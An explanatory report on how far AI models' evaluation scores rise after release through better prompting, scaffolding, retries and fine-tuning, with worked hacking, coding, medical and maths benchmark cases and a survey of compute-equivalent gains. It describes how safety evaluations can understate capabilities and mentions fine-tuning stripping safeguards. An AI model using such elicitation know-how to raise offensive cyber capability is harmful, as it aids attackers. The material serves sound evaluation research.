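# How much AI models improve after release through better prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning

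## What an evaluation score measures and what can raise it later

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these tests before a model is released, often to find out whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The result is a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that read and write text in small pieces called tokens (roughly three quarters of an English word each). Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are learned during training.

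An evaluation score depends on both the model and the test conditions, and those conditions change after release. Users find better prompts and programmers build software around the model, so it may later solve a task it once failed, even with the same weights. The more scores rise this way, the less reassuring a low score should be.

### The parts of an evaluation

Testers first choose the tasks and write a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. For work that takes many steps, they add a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. They set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write while attempting a task. They also decide how many attempts to allow and whether to tell the model when one is wrong. A scoring rule then turns the outputs into a number.

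An invented task shows how much these choices can change a score. A shop's payment log has 40,000 lines, the shop charged one customer twice, and the model must name that customer. With a bare prompt, the testers paste in as much of the log as fits and ask for the answer. The duplicate charge is further down, so the model names a plausible but wrong customer and scores zero. The testers then give the same model, with unchanged weights, the whole file and a way to run code. It writes a program to look for repeated charges. The program crashes on an odd date format, the scaffold passes the error message back, and the model fixes the program. Suppose the model names the right customer in 40% of attempts. If the testers allow three independent attempts and count the task as solved when any one succeeds (pass@3), the chance of success is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If the token budget ran out before the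 model could fix the program, the score would fall back to about zero.

Which of these numbers is fair depends on whether the user can try several answers and keep the one that works. A burglar with three keys can do this easily, but an accountant who sends the client the first answer can't.

Real evaluations involve the same choices on a larger scale. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. All six models used the same scaffold, which provided a command line and Python for software and mathematics tasks but no tools for pure question answering. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier parts with a summary.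 A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. It received each answer's score in half the runs, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other half. Automatic tests graded three of the benchmarks, and a second language model graded the other two.

Testers differ in how many tokens they let a model use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical published budget is 64,000 tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, nearly 80 times as many. Readers can't tell the budget from a headline percentage. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

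### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools, generating several answers and picking the best, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. The institute describes elicitation as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. To address this, it proposes a checklist that has researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, look for egregious failures, try all the promising prompting methods, and report failed experiments as well as successful ones.

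The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. It has a definite value only for a stated level of effort and date. For the payment log, the gap above the bare prompt is 40 percentage points for a programmer with an afternoon and one attempt, and 78 points for the same programmer with three attempts. Both figures will be out of date if someone publishes a better scaffold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind concede in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so no clear boundary marks when testers have done enough.

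How much elicitation evaluators do therefore depends on their purpose. Shah and colleagues want the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of post-training enhancement, meaning any technique that raises performance after a model's main training. They consider outdoing every likely attacker too conservative and a poor use of effort. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. It asks only for the level of elicitation that suits the question, and the right target may be typical everyday performance. Two competent teams, each following a different one of these documents, can report different gaps for the same model.

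METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in 2024 for estimating a reachable score without doing all the work of reaching it. Testers divide their tasks into a development set, on which they may experiment, and a test set. They give the model basic fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small amount of data) so that it follows instructions and uses tools, and they add the best scaffold they have. Then they read the failed runs and sort the failures:

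- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. The scaffold cut off the instructions, say, or the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Testers repair these even on the test set, or count the run as a success.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to reduce such failures on the development set, and any that turn up on the test set stand.
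- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. An agent that checks every step and so runs out of tokens is an example. Testers may repair tradeoffs at test time, or make a reasonable attempt on the development set and let the rest stand.

Testers stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests having another team check this afterwards by trying to improve the result. The same check happens, usually unplanned, when someone retests a released model and beats its first score.

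This procedure relies heavily on judgement. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. Counting a refusal as a success assumes that the model would have done the task competently if it had tried, which testers have not observed. In the overview of its evaluation resources, METR warns that the method overestimates a model's abilities if testers label real failures as spurious.

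Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they report, because the prompts will partly fit those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five tasks for free exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and an untouched 20–30% for the final score.

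### Where later gains come from

The developer can keep training the model after an evaluation. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints (saved states of the weights) of its model Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which testers stage attacks. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a reader who knew only the earlier result would have underestimated the newer checkpoint.

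Users usually can't change a model's weights, but they can change its prompts and scaffolding. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, while keeping the model and its reasoning setting fixed. Each scaffold that scored higher also used more tokens, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. The results don't establish whether it does, because an agent that reaches more levels also has more levels on which to spend tokens. The cause matters little for what the model can be made to do, but it does matter for who can afford to do it.

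Outsiders can fine-tune a model if they have its weights, either because the developer published them or because somebody stole them. METR gives this possibility as a reason to test more than the model as shipped, and Shah and colleagues add that fine-tuning easily removes a model's safeguards. Once copies of the weights are in circulation, the developer cannot stop outsiders from fine-tuning them.

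A higher score proves that the ability was already within reach when the model was first tested only if the model's weights haven't changed since. Further training, whoever does it, may bring out an existing ability or add a new one, and the higher score doesn't show which.

A new, larger model has its own first score, and its lead over its predecessor does not show how well anyone tested the predecessor. Names are a poor guide to whether a model is new, since developers often do not disclose whether a new version was trained from scratch or built by further training an existing model.

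### Units for measuring a gain

Suppose a better scaffold lifts one model from 30% to 38% and another from 90% to 98%. Both gains are 8 percentage points, but either could be larger by another measure.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Relative gain in successes | Relative fall in failures | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 38% | 8 | 27% | 11% | 0.36 |
| 90% to 98% | 8 | 9% | 80% | 1.69 |

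A model that improves from 30% to 38% has a larger relative gain in successes than one that improves from 90% to 98%, but a smaller relative reduction in failures. Log-odds avoid the choice between these measures, because swapping successes for failures only reverses the sign. The log-odds of a success rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first model's log-odds rise from ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 to −0.49, a gain of 0.36, and the second's rise from 2.20 to 3.89, a gain of 1.69. The second gain is nearly five times the first, which fits the intuition that removing four of every five remaining errors is hard.

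Log-odds are not finite at 0% or 100%, so measuring the gain of a model that goes from no successes to a few requires some convention for handling the zero. Relative gains are also a poor measure near zero, where a small absolute gain can be a large multiple of the starting score. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand, who used tools and step-by-step reasoning to improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A score capped at 100% can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or below.

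For long tasks, evaluators often use the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Each doubling of task length then lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, so a given gain in log-odds multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If each doubling halves the odds of success, the gain of 0.36 multiplies the horizon by 1.4 and the gain of 1.69 multiplies it by 5.4. If the odds fall more slowly with task length, the same gains multiply the horizon by more.

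The time-horizon factor is useful because it can be converted into calendar time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon equaled about seven months of progress.

The measure is imprecise. In a note on its limits, METR (2026) put the historical error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models, because it was running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, so a factor measured in one domain should not be applied to another. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,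 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some surveys use another unit, compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much as an enhancement does.

### Why the size of the gap matters

Shah and colleagues explain that developers typically use these evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities, and so needs no special safeguards. If someone later finds a technique that brings out those abilities, the developer will already have released the model without enough protection.

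*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks and identifies a weakness that careful testing cannot remove. A nation state may have data that the evaluators lack, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and could use it to get more out of the model than they did. The template proposes setting the danger threshold conservatively low to allow for this, but how low depends on how much more the state could get.

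Companies have been vague about whether their testing draws out as much capability as an attacker could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for justifying its elicitation methods. The company named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but offered no evidence that its efforts would match an attacker's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. A low score therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, unless cheating, memorised answers or overfitting has inflated it.

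A score that is only a lower bound on a model's ability can still be informative if later improvements are small enough. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and attackers can add 0.5 in log-odds to the score the testers measured. A model that scored 45% could then reach 57%, so the company would be wrong to call it safe. The company would be right about a model that scored 20%, because it could reach only 29%. If attackers could add 1.5, however, that model would reach 53% and also be dangerous.

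## Released models that scored much higher when tested again

Both of those margins are realistic. Released models retested on the same tasks have gained from about 0.3 to nearly 4 in log-odds. These figures come from teams that had a success to publish, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

Few papers cleanly show a released model improving, because they tend to compare a new result with the best earlier one, regardless of which model produced it. Several of the best-known gains shrink when the model and tasks are kept the same.

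### GPT-4o on a high-school hacking test

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 "capture the flag" tasks, aimed at high-school students, in which a model must find a hidden string of text (the flag) using a command line. The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for its Gemini 1.0 model in March 2024, and that September the developers of an agent called EnIGMA reported 72 of 100. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

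The models and task lists changed as scores rose from 29% to 95% in nine months, so better elicitation may not explain all of the increase. Palisade dropped 15 tasks as unsolvable, mostly because they relied on unavailable internet resources. Leaving those out would by itself raise the original 40% to as much as 47%, and EnIGMA's 72% to as much as 85%.

The same paper contains a much better comparison. Palisade first ran an August 2024 snapshot (a fixed, dated version) of GPT-4o in a setup close to the original one. The model could take ten actions per task and saw only its last five commands and their outputs, with each output cut to 500 characters. It solved 26 of 85 tasks in a single attempt. After the team had worked on the agent for some weeks, the same snapshot solved 79 with up to five attempts per task, a gain of 3.4 in log-odds. The published figure of 81 comes from a version in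 which a second model, o1-preview, wrote the plans, so o1-preview accounts for only two tasks.

Turtayev and colleagues made ordinary changes. They showed the model its full history, raised the limit to 30 turns, installed software that the model kept trying to use, and had it return commands in a fixed format. The most important change was a prompting method called ReAct, in which the model writes down what it makes of the latest output before choosing its next action. They then undid the other changes one at a time. The model solved eight fewer tasks with the old command format, four fewer with a ten-turn limit, three fewer without the planning step, and three fewer without the extra software.

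There are two reasons to distrust the result. The team tuned the agent on the same 85 tasks it reported results for, holding none back. The models may also have seen the answers in training. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an agent submitting flags that belonged to other tasks, so they asked it to guess flags without solving anything. It got nine right. Seven of those came within two turns, which suggested to them that the tasks were easy rather than memorized.

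Memorised flags can't explain much of the gain, though. In the worst case, all nine tasks are worthless as evidence, and the improved agent solved all of them while the original setup solved none. Removing them would still leave a gain of 3.1, from 26 of 76 tasks to 70 of 76. This check wouldn't catch subtler memorisation, such as recalling the method but not the flag, but that would have helped the model in the first test too.

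More seriously, the first score may have been too low. In Palisade's rerun of the original setup, GPT-4o solved only 26 tasks in one attempt, while the older GPT-4 solved 40. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been that much worse at hacking. It is more likely that the setup suited it badly and that part of the later gain came from fixing a poor test.

### Project Naptime and the missing instructions

In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether a model can find and trigger memory errors in small programs. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Two researchers at Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, thought the format of the test explained much of the failure. The model was given an entire source file and had to answer without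 writing out its reasoning or running the program.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) retested two of the models Meta had tested, using a scaffold called Project Naptime. It lets the model browse the code, run Python, watch the program in a debugger, and submit an answer that the scaffold checks automatically. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. On the buffer overflow tests, which award partial marks, GPT-4 Turbo's average rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 when the best of ten attempts counted. Shah and colleagues cite the twentyfold improvement, which uses the best of ten attempts; with a single attempt, the improvement is fourteenfold.

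The single-attempt gain is 3.8 in log-odds, the largest of any case here, but the starting score is so low that small errors in it noticeably change the gain. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's test, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.02, and the gain from that score is 4.8.

Their other headline figure, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests, needs more correction:

- The 0.24 was the best score of any model in Meta's paper. GPT-4 Turbo's own score was 0.16, which would make the gain look even larger, at 2.8.
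- The Naptime team added software that detects memory errors more reliably. This change to the test doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's original prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32.
- Some tasks had an unintended and much easier solution. Glazunov and Brand found this themselves, removed it and ran everything again.

On the corrected tasks, with the error detector enabled and 20 attempts per method, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. That is a gain of 0.95 in log-odds, about a third of the gain calculated from the uncorrected scores.

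Naptime's effect also depended heavily on the model. On buffer overflows, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.21 over 20 attempts with Naptime, barely above its 0.19 with Meta's prompt. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model must chain several tool calls correctly to benefit from such a scaffold, and smaller models often fail at some step.

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the 20-attempt score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model on a buffer overflow task from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The sentence said that solving the task requires exploiting a vulnerability, which was missing from Meta's prompt and, at first, from the Naptime prompt as well. The gain of up to 2.0 in log-odds is larger than most scaffolds achieve.

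### Smaller gains in medicine and mathematics

GPT-4 improved after release even on a test where it already did well. MedQA contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI tested it with deliberately simple prompts to see what it could do out of the box, and it scored about 81%. Eight months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of just over 90%, without any extra training.

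The method, Medprompt, has three parts. For each exam question, it finds similar questions in a training set and adds them to the prompt as worked examples. GPT-4 writes the reasoning in those examples, given the correct answers. GPT-4 then answers the exam question several times with the options in a different order, and the most common answer is used. This takes about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialised medical system, which used up to 44 per question.

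The gain is 0.75 in log-odds, and overfitting can't account for it. Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until the prompts were final. Accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than on the rest. However, OpenAI issued an updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and if the two studies used different snapshots, the update could explain some of the gain.

The choice of starting point matters even more in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reports a score of 84.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Plain GPT-4 had scored 42.2%, and the best previous method, which the abstract uses for comparison, had reached 53.9%. GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a newer version of the model that can run programs, scored 69.7% with a basic prompt. The 84.3% came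 from this same model, so the gain from elicitation is 15 points, or 0.85 in log-odds. The other two baselines, which did not use that model, would give gains of 42 and 30 points.

Two changes produced the higher score. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to check its answer with code, and the model would then correct itself if the check failed. They also sampled several solutions per problem and took a vote, giving more weight to answers that had passed their own check. Tools alone can also help. In one of the paper's experiments, letting this model run code once per problem, instead of not at all, added 6.9 points.

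### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the problem of the baseline

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and each fix is graded with the project's own tests. People often cite its results to show how much a scaffold can add. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in work linked to the evaluation group Apollo Research, got 33.1% from the October 2024 snapshot of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold kept as simple as possible. The best result they knew of from a public scaffold using Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2%, which is 29 points higher, or 1.2 in log-odds.

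But Anthropic reported 49% for the October model at launch. The gap from that score is 13 points, or 0.54, so more than half of the apparent gain was already available on the first day.

The two scaffolds behind these first scores both gave the model a command line and a file editor, and neither sampled several solutions and picked the best. But Apollo's runs stopped after 50 messages, while Anthropic let the model continue until it ended the run itself or filled its 200,000-token context. Anthropic notes that many successful runs took hundreds of turns. It also put a lot of effort into the tools, rewriting their descriptions wherever the model misunderstood them and requiring full file paths because the model lost track of which folder it was in. The message limit alone could plausibly explain much of the shortfall, but nobody has tested this.

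The right baseline depends on whose score the reader wants to correct. The relevant gain is 0.54 for a developer's launch figure and closer to 1.2 for the score of an outside tester who had a few weeks and a generic scaffold. Both numbers are somewhat uncertain because Pimpale and colleagues do not say whether the 62.2% came from the October snapshot or the June one, which has the same name. The June snapshot scored only 26.9% with their scaffold, and the gain from that baseline would be 1.5.

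Other results also show that outsiders could beat the launch score within months. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) compares two leaderboard entries that used the same October snapshot. By late December, the open-source agent OpenHands ranked third, while Anthropic's own entry had fallen to ninth. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab that drafts many fixes for each issue, runs model-written tests, and has the model choose among the leading candidates. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 57.4% of the issues, and running the whole benchmark cost about $2,300, or less than $5 per issue. The lab also reports 66.2%, but it reached that figure by choosing among fixes from several other teams' systems, so it isn't a score for Claude.

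These leaderboard scores may all be too high. Epoch AI sees a high risk that models saw the solutions in training, and stricter tests later changed the ranking of about a quarter of the entries. Epoch AI also judges that performance on this benchmark depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. To address this, SWE-bench now publishes a separate comparison that runs every model in the same minimal agent. This makes the models easier to rank but doesn't show the highest score each could reach.

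Apollo's 33% is also an example of the reverse, where independent testers score a released model well below its developer's figure. A smaller gap appeared with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. An agent of about 100 lines of code solved 65% of the benchmark with it, while Anthropic had reported 70% using an unpublished scaffold. That shortfall is 0.23 in log-odds, compared with 0.66 for Apollo's test of the older model. By 2025 developers were training models specifically for this kind of work, which may be why the simple agent scored only slightly lower. If so, gains from the GPT-4 era will overstate how much a better scaffold improves a current model on ordinary coding tasks.

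Pimpale and colleagues also forecast how agents would do with low and high elicitation. Their low forecast extrapolates from their own simple scaffold, and their high forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards. For January 2026 they predicted 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds. On Cybench, a set of harder hacking tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%, a difference of only 0.5. They suspect the second gap is smaller because far fewer people had tried to get good results on Cybench. A small gap between published scores may therefore only reflect how little effort has gone into raising them.

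The forecasts have agents reaching 90% on SWE-bench around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028, nearly two years later, with low elicitation. The low forecast is based on the scaffold that scored 33% where Anthropic got 49%, so the gap is probably smaller for anyone starting from a developer's score.

### The cases compared

The table uses the fairest baseline available for each case. Where both scores come from a single study, there is no delay to report.

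| Model and test | First score | Later score | Delay | What changed | Cost or effort | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.71 (one attempt) | 2 months | Room to reason, tools, automatic checking | Up to 16 steps per attempt; scaffold in development since mid-2023 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26/85 (one attempt) | 79/85 (five attempts) | Same study, 4 months after the snapshot's date | ReAct prompting, full history, more turns, more attempts | Some weeks of work on the agent | 3.4 |
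| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 memory corruption, corrected tasks | 0.32 (20 attempts) | 0.55 (20 attempts) | Same study | As for buffer overflow | As for buffer overflow | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, MATH | 69.7% | 84.3% | Same study | Self-checking with code, weighted voting | One added sentence, several solutions per problem | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, MedQA | About 81% | Just over 90% | 8 months | Chosen examples, written reasoning, voting | About a tenth of the calls Med-PaLM 2 needed | 0.75 |
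| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 49% | 62.2% | About 2 months | Best public scaffold | Not stated | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 49% | 57.4% | 3 months | Many candidate fixes, then selection | About $2,300 for 500 issues | 0.34 |

The two largest gains were much larger than the rest, and both followed a first test that had handicapped the model. Meta's prompt forbade the model to reason, and the InterCode setup hid most of the model's own earlier work from it. Later teams added between 0.3 and 1 where the first testers had given the model a reasonable chance. MedQA fits this pattern least well because its first prompts were deliberately basic, but a basic prompt can go wrong in fewer ways on a multiple-choice exam than on a hacking task.

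The way testers obtained a score is the best clue to how far it might rise. If the model could not reason, use tools or see its own earlier steps, a gain of 3 or more is quite possible, but seven rows covering five models are too few to estimate the probability.

### Whether simple retries would have done as well

Several of the later tests allowed more attempts than the first ones did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that simple retries can match elaborate agents. If they are right, much of the improvement that seems to come from clever scaffolding comes from the extra attempts.

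In Palisade's data, retries alone produced a quarter of the full gain. Ten attempts with the original setup raised GPT-4o from 26 solved tasks to 43, a gain of 0.84 in log-odds. The improved agent solved 79 tasks with five attempts, a gain of 3.4.

The results for Naptime are more mixed. One Naptime attempt takes up to 16 steps, so it makes about as many calls to the model as 20 retries of Meta's one-shot prompt, though each call is longer because the history builds up. Glazunov and Brand report scores for both methods with four models on two sets of tests. With the corrected memory corruption tasks, Naptime scores higher in three of the eight comparisons, the retries score higher in three, and two are ties.

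However, Naptime's largest leads are much bigger than those from retries. On buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.71 in one Naptime attempt and 0.20 in 20 retries, and Google's larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averages 0.40 and 0.02. Where retries score higher, the difference is at most 0.15. On the memory corruption tasks, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 0.32 with retries and 0.22 with Naptime.

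The split probably comes from what each test requires. The memory corruption tests require only a crash, which varied guesses will sometimes cause, but full marks on a buffer overflow test require a precisely constructed input. Retries on the buffer overflow tests produced only partial successes, worth half marks, and Glazunov and Brand expected the retry score to level off around 0.50 however many guesses they allowed.

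The objection is stronger against needlessly elaborate agents. Palisade also tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of action in parallel and keeps the most promising. It did no better than the simpler agent, and the team found that repeated attempts with ReAct worked better. The planning step let the agent solve only three more tasks. Once a model can reason, act and see the results, more scaffolding seems to add little that another attempt wouldn't.

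Retries also help less when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. In a hacking task, success is obvious because the program crashes or the flag is accepted. Bug fixes and medical answers have no such signal, so CodeMonkeys and Medprompt both needed a way to choose among their attempts.

### Published studies with unreported settings

These cases all depend on a record of how the first test was run, which most academic papers leave out. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science, and had the full text of about a quarter of them. Among those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% said whether the mode was on. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, 6% said whether it had any. 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

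The papers also tend to test weak models. The audit found that the median paper's best model was 10.5 points behthe strongest one available at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Its exact size is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, so the audit assumed one six months before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model rated on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points.

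Testing an old model and testing it carelessly are separate mistakes, and only careless testing belongs in an estimate of the elicitation gap. The audit can't isolate careless testing, because an unreported setting isn't necessarily a bad one and the audit didn't rerun any of the studies to see whether their results would change.

It does offer an illustration in which nine successive downgrades lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. But the three steps based on direct measurements on the benchmark also switch to an older model, and the other six are estimates interpolated from the nearest published comparisons. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much any single model would have gained from better elicitation.

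The audit does show that readers usually can't tell whether a disappointing result came from a test that held the model back, like Meta's, or from a competent one, like Anthropic's. About half of the abstracts make this worse by drawing conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the specific model tested. The audit proposes adding only two sentences to the methods section, giving the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed and whether reasoning was on.

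## Literature surveys that convert gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results for fourteen post-training enhancements and estimates how much more training compute (the calculation spent on training a model) would have produced the same improvement. It was the first systematic attempt to compare these gains with those from training a bigger model, which is the usual way to improve one. Log-odds put gains from different tests on one scale but don't provide that comparison.

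They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. In principle, finding it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach the enhanced score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

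A gain of 5 means the enhanced model does as well on a given test as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute. The enhancement may still be much less useful overall than five times the compute, because extra training helps with most tasks, whereas an enhancement such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

Davidson and colleagues used existing results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain, since the larger model still performs worse.

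### Gains and costs in the survey

The survey covers five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives a selection. One-time cost is the compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and running cost is a multiple of the model's original running cost.

| Enhancement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
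|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search and other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding); about 2 on some other tests | None | 5–50× |
| Chain of thought: reasoning step by step | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on HumanEval (short programming tasks) | None | 80× |
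| A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | Solution choice | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| A verifier trained on individual reasoning steps | Solution choice | About 8 over an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1× |
| AlphaCode's training and selection methods | Solution choice | About 6 on competitive programming | 0.45% | Under 2× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |
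| Minerva: fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on easier science and mathematics tests; over 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1× |

Most of the gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some to increasing it more than 20 times. Epoch AI's summary of the survey gives 5 to 30 times as the typical range on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so an enhancement costing 0.1% as much would cost $50,000. Far more people can afford that, which is one reason they suggest a safety buffer when companies decide whether a model is safe to release.

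These costs leave out labour. People had to judge 800,000 individual reasoning steps to train the verifier. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,000 hours of work.

### Two of the estimates worked through

The verifier result comes from a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues on math word problems. They had a model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 100 times, then fine-tuned a copy of the model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest.

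With a verifier, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better than the 175-billion version that had only been fine-tuned on correct solutions. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The larger model therefore took about 26 times as much compute to train (175/6.7), which means the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was at least 26.

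The small model took much less compute to train than the large one, but each of its verified answers took nearly eight times as much compute as an ordinary answer from the large model. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one, while a single answer from the large model takes only about 26 times as much as one from the small model.

The estimate for the step-by-step verifier also assumes that each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points to the score. It needs this assumption because no small model overtook a large one. Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers at two scales. With the ordinary kind of verifier, using about 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. Training the small-scale verifier on individual steps instead raised the score by about 8 points, which under this assumption corresponds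 to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

The factor of 8 corresponds to a rise in score from 52% to about 60%, or 0.33 in log-odds, which is no larger than the smallest gain among the retested models. Scores on this test rise slowly with training compute, so a modest improvement is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

The score increase that corresponds to a given compute-equivalent gain also varies widely between tests. AlphaCode's methods, worth about 6 times the training compute, raised its billion-parameter model's score from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain of 0.66 in log-odds. LATS, worth at least 10 times the training compute, raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 48% to 87%, a gain of about 2. Using a compute-equivalent gain to correct a model's score therefore requires knowing how quickly scores on that test rise with compute.

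### Where the measure breaks down

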